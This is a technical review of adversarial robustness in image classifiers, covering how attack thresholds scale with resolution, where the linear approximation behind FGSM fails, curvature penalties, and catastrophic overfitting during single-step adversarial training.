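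The attacks used images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. Each dataset had 16 networks per resolution, one for each combination of four architectures and four treatments: ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and denoising of the input. The attacks searched for the smallest perturbation that would change each correct prediction. The recorded result was the mean squared error (MSE) that was enough to change the prediction for 90% of the images.

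This threshold fell as resolution rose on all three datasets. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the threshold for the most robust network at each resolution fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB. The MSE is the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by the number of coordinates, so it measures change per coordinate rather than total change. The table converts the thresholds into both quantities.

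| Dataset | Typical change per coordinate, in 8-bit levels, at 64 pixels | The same at 400 pixels | ℓ2 length at 64 pixels | ℓ2 length at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 1.2 |

At 400 pixels the attacker needs a smaller change to each coordinate than at 64, but a perturbation with a larger ℓ2 norm. So the larger images are easier to attack if we measure change per coordinate, but harder with a fixed ℓ2 budget. Change per coordinate is probably closer to what a viewer notices, which was also the reason for rescaling the ℓ2 budget in the √d theorems.

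The trend for the most robust networks is also weaker than the √d law. An image with 400 pixels per side has 39 times as many coordinates as one with 64, so under that law the typical change per coordinate would fall by a factor of 6.25 and the ℓ2 length would stay the same. In these networks, the change per coordinate fell by factors of 2.4 to 4.8. It fell more in some undefended networks, such as an ordinary ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, where it fell by a factor of 11 and the ℓ2 length fell from 0.29 to 0.16.

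Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. It could be either the design of neural networks or the way high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data. Their experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because larger images show finer detail and the networks generally classified them more accurately. A network may gain accuracy from fine detail that an attacker can alter with a small perturbation.

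One of the four architectures suggests that the number of network inputs can't be the whole explanation. It resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, then passes it to a frozen CLIP encoder from OpenAI. The encoder therefore has the same number of inputs at all four resolutions, but without any defence the MSE threshold on Food-30 still fell by a factor of 6.5.

### Attacks on part of the input

The number of coordinates can also vary for the attacker while the network stays the same. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, took trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and let PGD change the image only within a randomly chosen subspace, such as a random selection of coordinates. With k of the d dimensions available and an ℓp budget of ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on a single quantity:

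ε · (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Under an ℓ∞ budget, q = 1, so an attacker who can change only a tenth of the coordinates needs ten times the budget. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, changing about 15,000 random colour values by up to 10/255 each is as effective as changing all 150,528 by up to 1/255. Under an ℓ2 budget, the same attacker needs only about 3.2 times the budget.

Godfrey and colleagues derive the formula from a linear classifier. An attacker can change a linear score by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights on the coordinates it can perturb. A random selection of k coordinates contains, on average, a share k/d of the sum of |wᵢ|^q, and taking the q-th root gives the factor (k/d)^(1/q). The argument fails for an ℓ1 budget, where only the largest of these weights matters. The formula would then predict that k makes no difference, but a small random selection will probably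 miss the largest weights, and the measured success rates departed from the formula.

The close fit is good evidence that many small changes add up in trained networks much as they do in a linear model. But all the subspaces were random, and an attacker who chose the best coordinates would do better than the formula predicts.

Godfrey and colleagues go further and suggest that restricting an attacker to k dimensions is effectively the same as having k-dimensional data. For an ℓ∞ budget, the √d law contradicts this. If the attacker can change only k inputs of a fixed network, the gradient entries for those inputs keep their size, so the damage falls in proportion to k. A new network with only k inputs starts with larger weights, so its damage falls only in proportion to √k. Cutting the number of inputs to a hundredth would divide the damage by 100 in the fixed network but only by 10 in the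 new one.

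## What the linear approximation leaves out

The penalty formula and the √d law both predict the damage from an attack using only the slope of the loss at the clean input. If the loss curves within the perturbation budget, two separate errors can arise. The first is the difference between the FGSM loss and the penalised loss, which is the remainder of the linear approximation at the point FGSM reaches. The second is the difference between the worst-case loss and whichever of those two losses the trainer minimises, and it can be large even when the first is zero.

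### An exact prediction that misses the worst case

Suppose that the input is a single number, and that moving it by t raises the loss by

A sin²(πt/ε) + bt, with A and b positive

The sine term has zero slope at t = 0, so the input gradient is b and the penalty formula gives a predicted rise of bε. FGSM moves the input to t = ε, where the sine term is zero again, so the loss rises by exactly bε. But at t = ε/2, the loss has risen by A + bε/2. With A = 5, b = 0.1 and ε = 1, the penalty and FGSM both give a rise of 0.1, while the largest rise within the budget is 5.05.

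The two objectives also give the same parameter updates. If A and b are trainable, the derivative of either objective is zero with respect to A and ε with respect to b, so training lowers b and leaves A unchanged. Of the three claims about the equivalence, equal values and equal updates hold exactly here, but protection against the worst case fails.

The example is consistent with the earlier bound on the remainder. The input gradient has Lipschitz constant K = 2π²A/ε², so the bound Kε²/2 equals π²A, about ten times the true maximum error of A. For a fixed network, the bound guarantees a small remainder as the budget shrinks. But if we train a new network for each budget, the bump may narrow along with ε. K then grows like 1/ε², and the remainder need not shrink. With the numbers above, the linear term exceeds the curvature term only for attacks smaller than about 0.002, a five-hundredth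 of the training budget.

PGD-10 with steps of ε/4 finds the bump. Starting from the clean input, it climbs to ε/2, overshoots to 3ε/4, then alternates between these two points and ends at ε/2 after the tenth step. Two steps of ε/2 would miss the bump, because the slope at ε/2 is still b and the second step moves to ε.

### Flat at one point, low at another

The two methods use different information about the loss, so they fail on different loss shapes. The table lists four ways the loss might change along the FGSM direction, with ε = 1.

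| Rise in loss at distance t | Gradient penalty | Rise at the FGSM point | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5t | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.1t + 5t² | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 20t(1 − t) | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 sin²(πt) + 0.1t | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.05 |

The second row is a smooth version of the earlier example with a kink. The gradient penalty is almost zero, but FGSM training penalizes the full rise. In the third row, the loss climbs steeply and comes back down before the FGSM point. FGSM training therefore doesn't penalize this shape, while the gradient penalty is four times that of a straight line with the same largest rise. Using both objectives would penalize the shapes in the second and third rows but not the one in the fourth.

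Gradient masking is a state in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradients near the data don't lead an attack to them. Either failure can cause it. When the loss is nearly flat at the data point, small irregularities can determine the signs of the gradient. When the loss rises and then falls back within the step, the gradient may be large and point in a useful direction, but the full step goes too far. In the third row, an attacker who moved half as far would find the worst case.

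FGSM uses only the signs of the input gradient, so a small gradient isn't enough to stop it. In the earlier logistic regression example, large weights brought the penalty close to zero, but the signs stayed correct and FGSM still found the worst perturbation.

### Degenerate solutions

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that if the family of networks is flexible enough, the FGSM objective has at least two kinds of global minimum. In one, no allowed perturbation produces a high loss. In the other, which the paper calls degenerate, the linear approximation is so poor that FGSM finds a harmless perturbation even though harmful ones exist within the budget. The FGSM loss is close to zero in both cases, so minimizing it does not favor the robust network.

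The gradient penalty also has degenerate solutions. A network that classifies every training image correctly and confidently, with an input gradient near zero at each one, has almost no penalised loss, regardless of how it behaves a short distance away.

Such solutions exist, but training may not find them. Tramèr and colleagues provide evidence on whether it does from Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier from Google, which they examined after single-step adversarial training with a budget of 16/256. The training attack was a variant of FGSM that takes one sign step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Both versions in the table misclassify 22% of clean images.

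| Measurement | Ordinary training | Single-step training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after one step, as a share of the loss after an iterative attack | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average norm of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Error rate after one step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Error rate after a random step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
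| Error rate after two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

(The paper describes the first figure as getting "within 19%" of the optimum, but it treats the fall to 7% as a worse approximation, so the figures must be shares.)

The gradient norm went up, so this network did not become robust to one step by flattening the loss at the data. It looks more like the third row of the earlier table than the second. Much of the explanation lies in the random step, which spends half the budget moving every pixel up or down at random before the attack computes a gradient. This more than doubled the adversarially trained network's error rate, and raised it more than a second gradient step did. Near the data, therefore, a random direction was a better first step than the network's gradient. A second network, Inception ResNet v2, also became much more vulnerable after the random step, but for that network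 two gradient steps were still slightly more effective than a random step followed by a gradient step.

Tests across networks also indicate that adversarial training weakened the perturbations computed from the network's own gradient. Perturbations computed on Inception v4 gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 36.3%, compared with 26.6% for its own. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were unusually weak against Inception v4, giving an error rate of 31.1%, compared with 39.2% for those from the ordinary Inception v3. They should still have worked on other networks if training had only taught the network to resist a particular kind of perturbation.

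Tramèr and colleagues therefore generated some of the training perturbations on other, fixed networks, which the trained network's parameters can't influence. In two versions of Inception v3 trained this way, a single-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 7%. The highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. But the networks remained about as vulnerable as before to iterative attacks on their own gradients, so removing much of the masking did not make them robust.

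*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compares how much FGSM and PGD raise the loss over the course of FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Early on, the two attacks raised it by about the same amount, but by the end they differed greatly at a budget of 8/255. With PGD training the difference stayed small throughout, so a network can keep its loss close to linear over this budget if the attack used in training penalizes departures from linearity.

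### Where the bending comes from

Cross-entropy is curved even when the class scores are linear in the input. In the logistic example, this curvature alone made the penalty account for only a third of the damage. But cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so with linear scores the loss is also convex in the perturbation. A convex function never lies below its tangent, and on a line segment it is largest at one of the ends. The curvature of cross-entropy can therefore make the penalty too small, as in the second row of the table of shapes, but it can't produce the bumps in the third and fourth rows, which require scores that are nonlinear in the input.

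Smooth activation functions are one reason scores bend. The slope of softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), which smoothed the kink in the earlier example, rises from 0 to 1 mostly for z between −4 and 4. In a sharper version, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, the slope rises by the same amount over a range β times narrower. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens et al., 2019) compared softplus with ReLU on CIFAR-10. With multi-step adversarial training, softplus raised accuracy under the paper's strongest attack from 46.9% to 49.8%. With TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the predicted probabilities under attack, softplus made almost no difference (50.5%, against 50.8% for ReLU).

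In a ReLU network, the scores change slope only at the boundaries between linear regions, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere. A zero Hessian at an input therefore doesn't show that the linear approximation is accurate nearby. For example, the score 5·max(0, t − 0.01) has a second derivative of zero at t = 0, but its slope jumps from 0 to 5 at t = 0.01.

A finite difference avoids the problem by comparing the gradients at two points a distance h apart, so it includes any kinks between them. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measures curvature this way for that reason.

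### How many linear regions does an attack cross?

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every linear piece of a ReLU network along a line through the input space. It works through the network one layer at a time. Along a piece where all the earlier layers are linear, the input to each ReLU unit changes at a constant rate and crosses zero at most once, so the crossing point can be found by division. The algorithm splits the piece at each crossing before moving to the next layer.

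They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM images that the network classified differently. Each line crossed many linear pieces, though it would have stayed within one if the network were linear around the image. On one of the two image datasets, the median ratio of pieces per unit of distance in the FGSM direction to that in a random direction was 1.36, and half of the lines had ratios between 0.99 and 1.76.

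These are relative densities, but another of their experiments allows a rough estimate of the counts. The line from an all-black image to a CIFAR-10 test image crossed about 2,600 pieces on average in their smallest convolutional network and 14,000 in their largest. A typical CIFAR-10 image is at an ℓ2 distance of about 30 from black, and an FGSM step of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. If the pieces were equally dense everywhere, such a step would cross roughly 150 pieces in the smallest network and 800 in the largest.

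A function can have many boundaries between its linear pieces and still bend little, because the slopes on either side of each boundary may be nearly the same. Sotoudeh and Thakur checked this by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradients in the pieces along the line to its FGSM image, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was over 250%. They conclude that Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

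The measurement rules out a nearly constant gradient, but it is weaker evidence about the penalty formula. The change in the loss depends only on the gradient's component along the attack, so gradients can differ a lot in other directions without affecting the prediction. Differences along the attack can also cancel.

Adversarially trained networks crossed fewer pieces for the same change in input, up to five times fewer. The reduction was largest for DiffAI, which trains networks using provable bounds on their output. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or is a side effect.

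### Bounding and penalising the linearity error

Qin and colleagues define the local linearity measure as the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ| over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is the quantity r from the derivation of the formula, so the same bound follows:

worst-case loss ≤ L(x) + ε‖g‖∗ + γ(ε, x)

In the sine example, γ = 5 and the bound allows a rise of 5.1, close to the true 5.05. The bound is much looser for 20t(1 − t), where the loss ends up 20 below its tangent, so γ = 20 and the bound allows a rise of 40 when the true maximum is 5. Finlay and Oberman's ω(ε) counts only errors where the loss lies above the linear approximation, which gives a tighter bound of 20. For training, it makes sense to count errors below the approximation too, because a loss that bends down before the FGSM point is what lets FGSM training fail.

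Qin and colleagues measured γ throughout adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, using different numbers of attack steps. It was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. An error of 10 is about four times the cross-entropy of guessing uniformly among ten classes, which is 2.3.

| Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a strong attack |
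|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

The difference is hardly visible in clean accuracy. Increasing the number of steps from four to sixteen raises accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points, which suggests that a more thorough search for the worst perturbation helps little once training keeps the loss close to linear.

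They then add the linearity error to the training loss:

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|g·δ′|

Here δ′ is the perturbation with the largest linearity error, and λ and μ are weights. The method searches for δ′ with a few gradient steps, starting from a random point because the linearity error and its slope are both zero at the clean input. The last term is at most ε‖g‖∗, and usually smaller, because δ′ need not point in the FGSM direction. So even with λ = μ = 1, the objective isn't quite the upper bound. In the sine example, δ′ is at t = ½ and the derivative of γ with respect to A is 1, so this objective does push A down.

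The most telling comparison is between two methods that each use two search steps. Adversarial training ended with 0% accuracy under the strong attack, while penalising the linearity error alone, with no slope term (μ = 0), gave 44.5%. A loss can be both steep and perfectly linear, but cross-entropy makes that combination difficult, so penalising the linearity error can also limit the slope. In logistic regression, let P be the probability of the correct class and let the attack lower the margin by Δ. The linear term is (1 − P)Δ and the quadratic term is ½P(1 − P)Δ². The square of the linear term is therefore at most 2/P times the quadratic term, so unless P is small, a loss with little curvature must also have little slope. Qin and colleagues prove a similar bound for several classes, with an extra term for the error of a quadratic approximation. On ImageNet, including the slope term still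 helped.

An ImageNet network trained with the full objective and two search steps reached 47.0% accuracy under a 4/255 attack, compared with 39.7% after adversarial training with thirty steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, however, accuracy under attack was 6.1% with the linearity penalty and 6.3% with adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 13 points lower with the penalty. Keeping the loss linear over such a large region seems to remove much of a network's ability to separate the classes.

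### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ordinary ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, and trained them on adversarial examples for 10 to 20 more epochs. They used finite differences at 100 test images to estimate the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure how strongly the loss curves in particular directions. Before the extra training, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Afterwards, the large ones were much smaller.

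Adversarial training narrowed the gap between weak and strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under twenty-step PGD. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. FGSM is therefore a much better guide to worst-case accuracy on a network that is already robust, and it is most misleading on non-robust networks, where an accurate test matters most.

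The gradient also became more closely aligned with the direction of largest curvature. The average cosine between them rose from 0.43 to 0.90, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. One would expect this if most of the remaining curvature came from cross-entropy, because the loss of a two-class model with a linear score curves only along the gradient.

To relate curvature to robustness, they approximate the loss of a two-class classifier by a quadratic function. Let c be the rise in loss that changes the prediction, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and u its direction, with length 1. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the prediction then has a length of at least

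(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

and at most the same expression with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖, where all norms are ℓ2 norms. With c = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and |g·u| = 0.5, the bounds are:

| Curvature ν | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

As the gradient goes to zero, both bounds approach √(2c/ν), which is 0.45 for ν = 10. A gradient penalty that removed the slope would therefore raise the distance from at most 0.40 to only 0.45, while removing the curvature and keeping the slope would raise it to at least 1. This estimate holds only where the quadratic approximation does, but it explains why a strong gradient penalty may achieve little on a sharply curved loss.

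Their curvature penalty compares the gradient at the clean input with the gradient a short way along the FGSM direction:

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂², where z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂

"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" sets the step size h to 1.5 and gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, the step moves each value by 0.03 of a level. If h were meant for a scale from 0 to 1, the step would move each value by 6.9 of the 255 levels, close to the test budget of 8. That fits much better with the paper's aim of measuring curvature beyond the immediate neighbourhood.

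They again started from ordinary networks and trained for 20 epochs with this penalty. Under twenty-step PGD at 8/255, ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training, and a larger network reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. Attacks with 100 steps barely lowered the larger network's accuracy, and a gradient-free attack was less effective than PGD, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain the gains. The penalty has no term for the slope itself. Its success fits the link between slope and curvature in cross-entropy, and the remaining gap with adversarial training may come from bending that a quadratic approximation misses.

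A penalty that compares only two gradients can miss nonlinearity between the two points. In the sine example, the slope at ε/2 and at ε is b, the same as at the clean input, so the penalty would be zero if the second point were at either distance. At ε/4 it would be large. Qin and colleagues search for the worst linearity error instead, which takes more computation but doesn't depend on choosing the right distance in advance.

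### A quadratic bound in the class scores

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* deals with the curvature of cross-entropy separately from the bending of the network. Let f(x) be the vector of class scores, p the predicted probabilities at the clean input, and y the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For any perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + (f(x + δ) − f(x))·(p − y) + ¼‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂²

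The proof requires only that the loss is cross-entropy, whose Hessian with respect to the scores never has an eigenvalue above ½. It doesn't require the network to be smooth, so the bound holds for ReLU networks at any perturbation budget. The trainer computes δ with an existing attack and minimises the right-hand side of the bound instead of the loss at the attacked point. For small FGSM perturbations, the middle term is approximately the gradient penalty ε‖g‖₁. The last term penalises large changes in the scores.

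In the logistic example with margin 3, where the attack lowers the margin by 2, the true loss is 0.31 and the gradient penalty gives 0.14. If the attack moves the two class scores by equal and opposite amounts, this bound gives 0.64, about twice the true loss.

The bound applies to the loss at the chosen δ, which may be far below the worst-case loss. If FGSM steps over a region of high loss, the scores at its endpoint may be almost the same as those at the clean input, in which case the bound is as low as the FGSM loss. The bound can improve the training signal from a given attack, but it can't find a perturbation that the attack misses.

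The experiments largely support this. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first for training with the usual loss and then for training with the bound throughout. Accuracy under attack is measured with AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from a random start | 84.3% → 71.1% | 43.3% → 38.5% |
| N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise before the step | 81.2% → 80.8% | 45.2% → 47.0% |
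| FGSM-CKPT, which varies the length of the step | 90.0% → 87.6% | 37.2% → 41.5% |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.5% → 80.2% | 48.3% → 49.9% |

The paper attributes the failure in the first row to poor perturbations, around which the bound may smooth the loss in the wrong places. The failure isn't consistent, since the same combination raised accuracy under attack from 45.2% to 46.7% on a larger network. For PGD, the gain shrank from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 at 16/255, as expected, because the bound is looser when the scores change more.

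Gains of about two points are also smaller than the variation between experiments. In a second set of runs, apparently with the same network and settings, N-FGSM reaches 49.0% with the usual loss and 51.3% with the bound. The improvement is similar, but both figures are about four points higher than in the first set.

The paper reports that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is smaller for networks trained with the bound, as evidence that the bound flattens the loss. ResNet-18 normally uses ReLU, which makes its scores piecewise linear in the image. If the paper computed the Hessian by exact differentiation, the eigenvalue reflects the slopes of the scores and the curvature of cross-entropy at each image, but not the changes of linear region between the image and the edge of the perturbation budget.

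## Catastrophic overfitting in single-step training

During FGSM training, a network can become fairly robust over many epochs and then, within one epoch, lose its robustness to multi-step attacks such as PGD while still resisting FGSM. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in 2020. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on the training examples and badly on new ones. Here the network has overfitted to the FGSM attack, so it fails under PGD even on the training images.

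FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation when the input gradient is constant throughout the perturbation budget. This is nearly true early in FGSM training, but further training makes the gradient vary within the budget, so using a single step is no longer justified.

### What happens to the gradient

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse with what they call gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, averaged over images. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the budget and close to 0 if the two gradients point in unrelated directions.

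When a ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255, three measurements on the test images changed at almost the same time, around epoch 23 of 30.

| Measurement | Before the collapse | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Before catastrophic overfitting began, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so a single step raised the loss nearly as much as many steps could. Afterwards, the FGSM and PGD perturbations pointed in unrelated directions.

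Gradient alignment does not measure the gradient's length, so it tests only part of the first-order equivalence. In logistic regression, the gradient always points along the weight vector, so the alignment is 1 at every budget. But in the earlier logistic example, the penalty formula accounted for only a third of the increase in loss. High alignment means that FGSM steps in a good direction, but the penalty formula can still be far off.

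### Budgets at which training collapses

On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255. Starting the attack from a random point extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, training with a random start gave 0% accuracy under PGD at a budget of only 8/255.

Using more attack steps raises the perturbation size at which catastrophic overfitting occurs, but larger perturbations can still cause it. Training with two-step PGD worked well on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but at 16/255 accuracy under attack averaged 9.9% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs must have kept their robustness while others lost it.

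Results on ImageNet are less consistent. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-50 had 20.6% accuracy under PGD after plain FGSM training and 0.1% after FGSM training with a random start. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, report the opposite for the same architecture and budget, with 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.5% with a random start. Neither table reports repeated runs, so which method fails near the limit may be due to chance.

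Mehouachi and Jabari say they fine-tuned all the networks in their table from pre-trained ones, using adversarial examples for 15 epochs, but they took the FGSM figures from an earlier paper. If the FGSM networks were also pre-trained, starting from a pre-trained network does not by itself prevent the collapse.

### One filter is enough

The collapse can also happen in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with a single convolutional layer of four small filters, using FGSM at 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6. One filter had turned into a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine-grained noise. This filter and the weights on its outputs then grew much larger than the others. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse.

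A network with only one filter shows how this can happen. The filter is applied to many patches of the image, and each patch has its own ReLU unit. On a patch with an active unit, the input gradient is a multiple of the filter, and on every other patch it is zero. If all the output weights have the same size, the alignment between a clean and a noisy image is

c / √(ab)

where a units are active on the clean image, b on the noisy one, and c on both. A Laplace filter gives mostly negative values on a clean image, so few units are active, but a little noise switches on nearly half of them. With 100 patches, 4 units active on the clean image, 50 on the noisy one and 2 on both, the alignment is 2/√200, or 0.14.

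FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image. In this example that gradient is zero on 96 of the 100 patches, so FGSM would leave them unchanged, even though small changes to them could activate units and alter the output.

Freshly initialised networks don't behave like this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that for a very wide single-layer network with random weights and no offsets, the alignment is at least 0.5 at any budget. The noise is as likely to raise a unit's input as to lower it, so a unit that is active on the clean image stays active with a probability of at least one half. Their ResNet-18 had an alignment of 0.85 at initialisation. FGSM therefore works at the start of training, and the failure develops later. In deep networks, though, they could not find particular filters responsible for the failure.

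### What a random start changes

Wong and colleagues proposed moving each coordinate by a random amount within the budget before taking a sign step of 1.25ε. They then move any coordinate that has left the budget back to the edge. They suggested that this random start helps by making the perturbations more diverse, because plain FGSM always moves each coordinate by exactly ε, up or down.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by restricting PGD in the same way. They trained with PGD-10 at 8/255 but pushed every coordinate of the final perturbation to plus or minus ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training, so full-sized changes with well-chosen signs are harmless.

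They argue instead that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. For a step of size α, the mean square change per coordinate is

ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

At ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the square root of this is about 7.1/255. If the random start only makes the perturbation smaller, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work equally well, and it did. The table gives changes in 8-bit levels, and the average movement assumes that the noise doesn't change the gradient's signs.

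| Training attack | Average movement along the gradient's signs | Root-mean-square change | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step of 8 | 8 | 8 | 36.4% |
| FGSM, step of 7 | 7 | 7 | 45.4% |
| Random start, step of 10 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 45.6% |

(All three runs stopped early if robustness began to collapse, which is why the first figure isn't zero.)

To first order, the second column is also the weight of the corresponding gradient penalty. The random start lowers this weight from 8/255 to about 6.9/255 and reduces the curvature term, which depends on the square of the change, by about a fifth. The step of 7 has nearly the same effect on both, so the similar accuracies are unsurprising.

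### Attacks that lower the loss

The first-order formula predicts that FGSM raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁, which is never negative. Around the time of the collapse, however, many FGSM examples have a lower loss than the clean images they came from. Following earlier work, *SORA* calls these FGSM examples abnormal adversarial examples.

This can happen only if the remainder is negative and larger in magnitude than the linear term. By the earlier bound for a loss with a Lipschitz gradient, that requires a perturbation budget above 2‖g‖₁/(Kd). This threshold falls when training shrinks the gradient faster than it shrinks the curvature constant K.

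The curvature of cross-entropy can't explain why the loss is lower at the end of the step than at the start, because it never takes the loss below its tangent. The class scores themselves must be nonlinear in the input within the perturbation budget. If the loss is roughly quadratic along the step, this drop also means that the loss peaks in the first half of the step.

Measurements in *SORA* agree with that picture. A collapsed network trained at 8/255 had high accuracy after an FGSM step of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply after a step of only 2/255. The loss in the earlier example, 20t(1 − t), likewise rises steeply and comes back down by the end of the FGSM step. Moving 6/255 against the gradient's signs also caused many errors, although to first order it should lower the loss.

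Such examples are nearly useless for adversarial training because the loss is already low at the points FGSM produces. *SORA* argues that training on them even makes the distortion worse, while training on points with higher loss lets the network recover.

One method, AAER, penalizes these abnormal examples. In *SORA*'s comparison at 8/255, it reached 17.2% accuracy under AutoAttack on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where plain FGSM training ended at 0%. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it reached only 1.9%, so the penalty is not always enough.

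### Why the training loss hardly changes

Most studies measure robustness once per epoch, which makes the collapse look instantaneous. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Across three random seeds, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

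With checkpoints every 50 batches, Pan found a short warning period before accuracy under PGD-10 dropped. The cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. About 16% of the previously robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and images with small margins tended to fail first. Images failed in a similar order in a separately trained network (a rank correlation of 0.48).

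To track the training loss during the collapse, Pan evaluated the model along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the current weights, recomputing the FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level along every path. On the paths that ended after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by a relative 69 to 77%, and the training loss was no lower at the collapsed weights.

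The reason is that the training loss uses only one perturbed point per image. If training raises the loss elsewhere in the budget but does not change it at the FGSM point, gradient descent does not reverse the increase. The height of the bump in the earlier sine example could change this way. Pan argues that the random noise of training makes a real network's weights drift in directions that leave the loss at the FGSM point unchanged.

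The loss is probably less flat than the 7.5% figure suggests. Pan trained with softened labels, a standard technique that moves part of each label's weight from the correct class to the others. If the technique spreads a weight of 0.4 evenly over all ten classes, the loss can never fall below about 1.44, and guessing uniformly gives 2.30. At a loss of 1.7, for example, a change of 7.5% is about 15% of the range between those two values.

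There is also evidence that the weights do more than drift. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network, the FGSM loss fell during the collapse while the PGD loss rose about tenfold, so gradient descent on the FGSM loss would tend to move the weights towards collapse. Pan's own account of plain FGSM training includes a persistent bias in the drift, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the training loss exerts almost no force in that direction.

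### Resetting the weights

The running average of the weights kept 44 to 46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout the collapse that Pan tracked. Pan therefore proposes replacing the weights with their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD-10 falls more than 8 points below its best value.

Much of the average's robustness may come from its lag behind the current weights. Each update moves it 0.05% of the way towards the current weights, so if those stayed fixed, it would cover only about 5% of the distance in 100 batches. On Pan's straight-line paths, robustness fell sharply only after 60 to 80% of the distance, which would take the average at least 1,800 batches to cover. Lag can't be the whole explanation, though, because in 7 of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the average did not collapse within 100 epochs. In the other four, it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current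 weights did.

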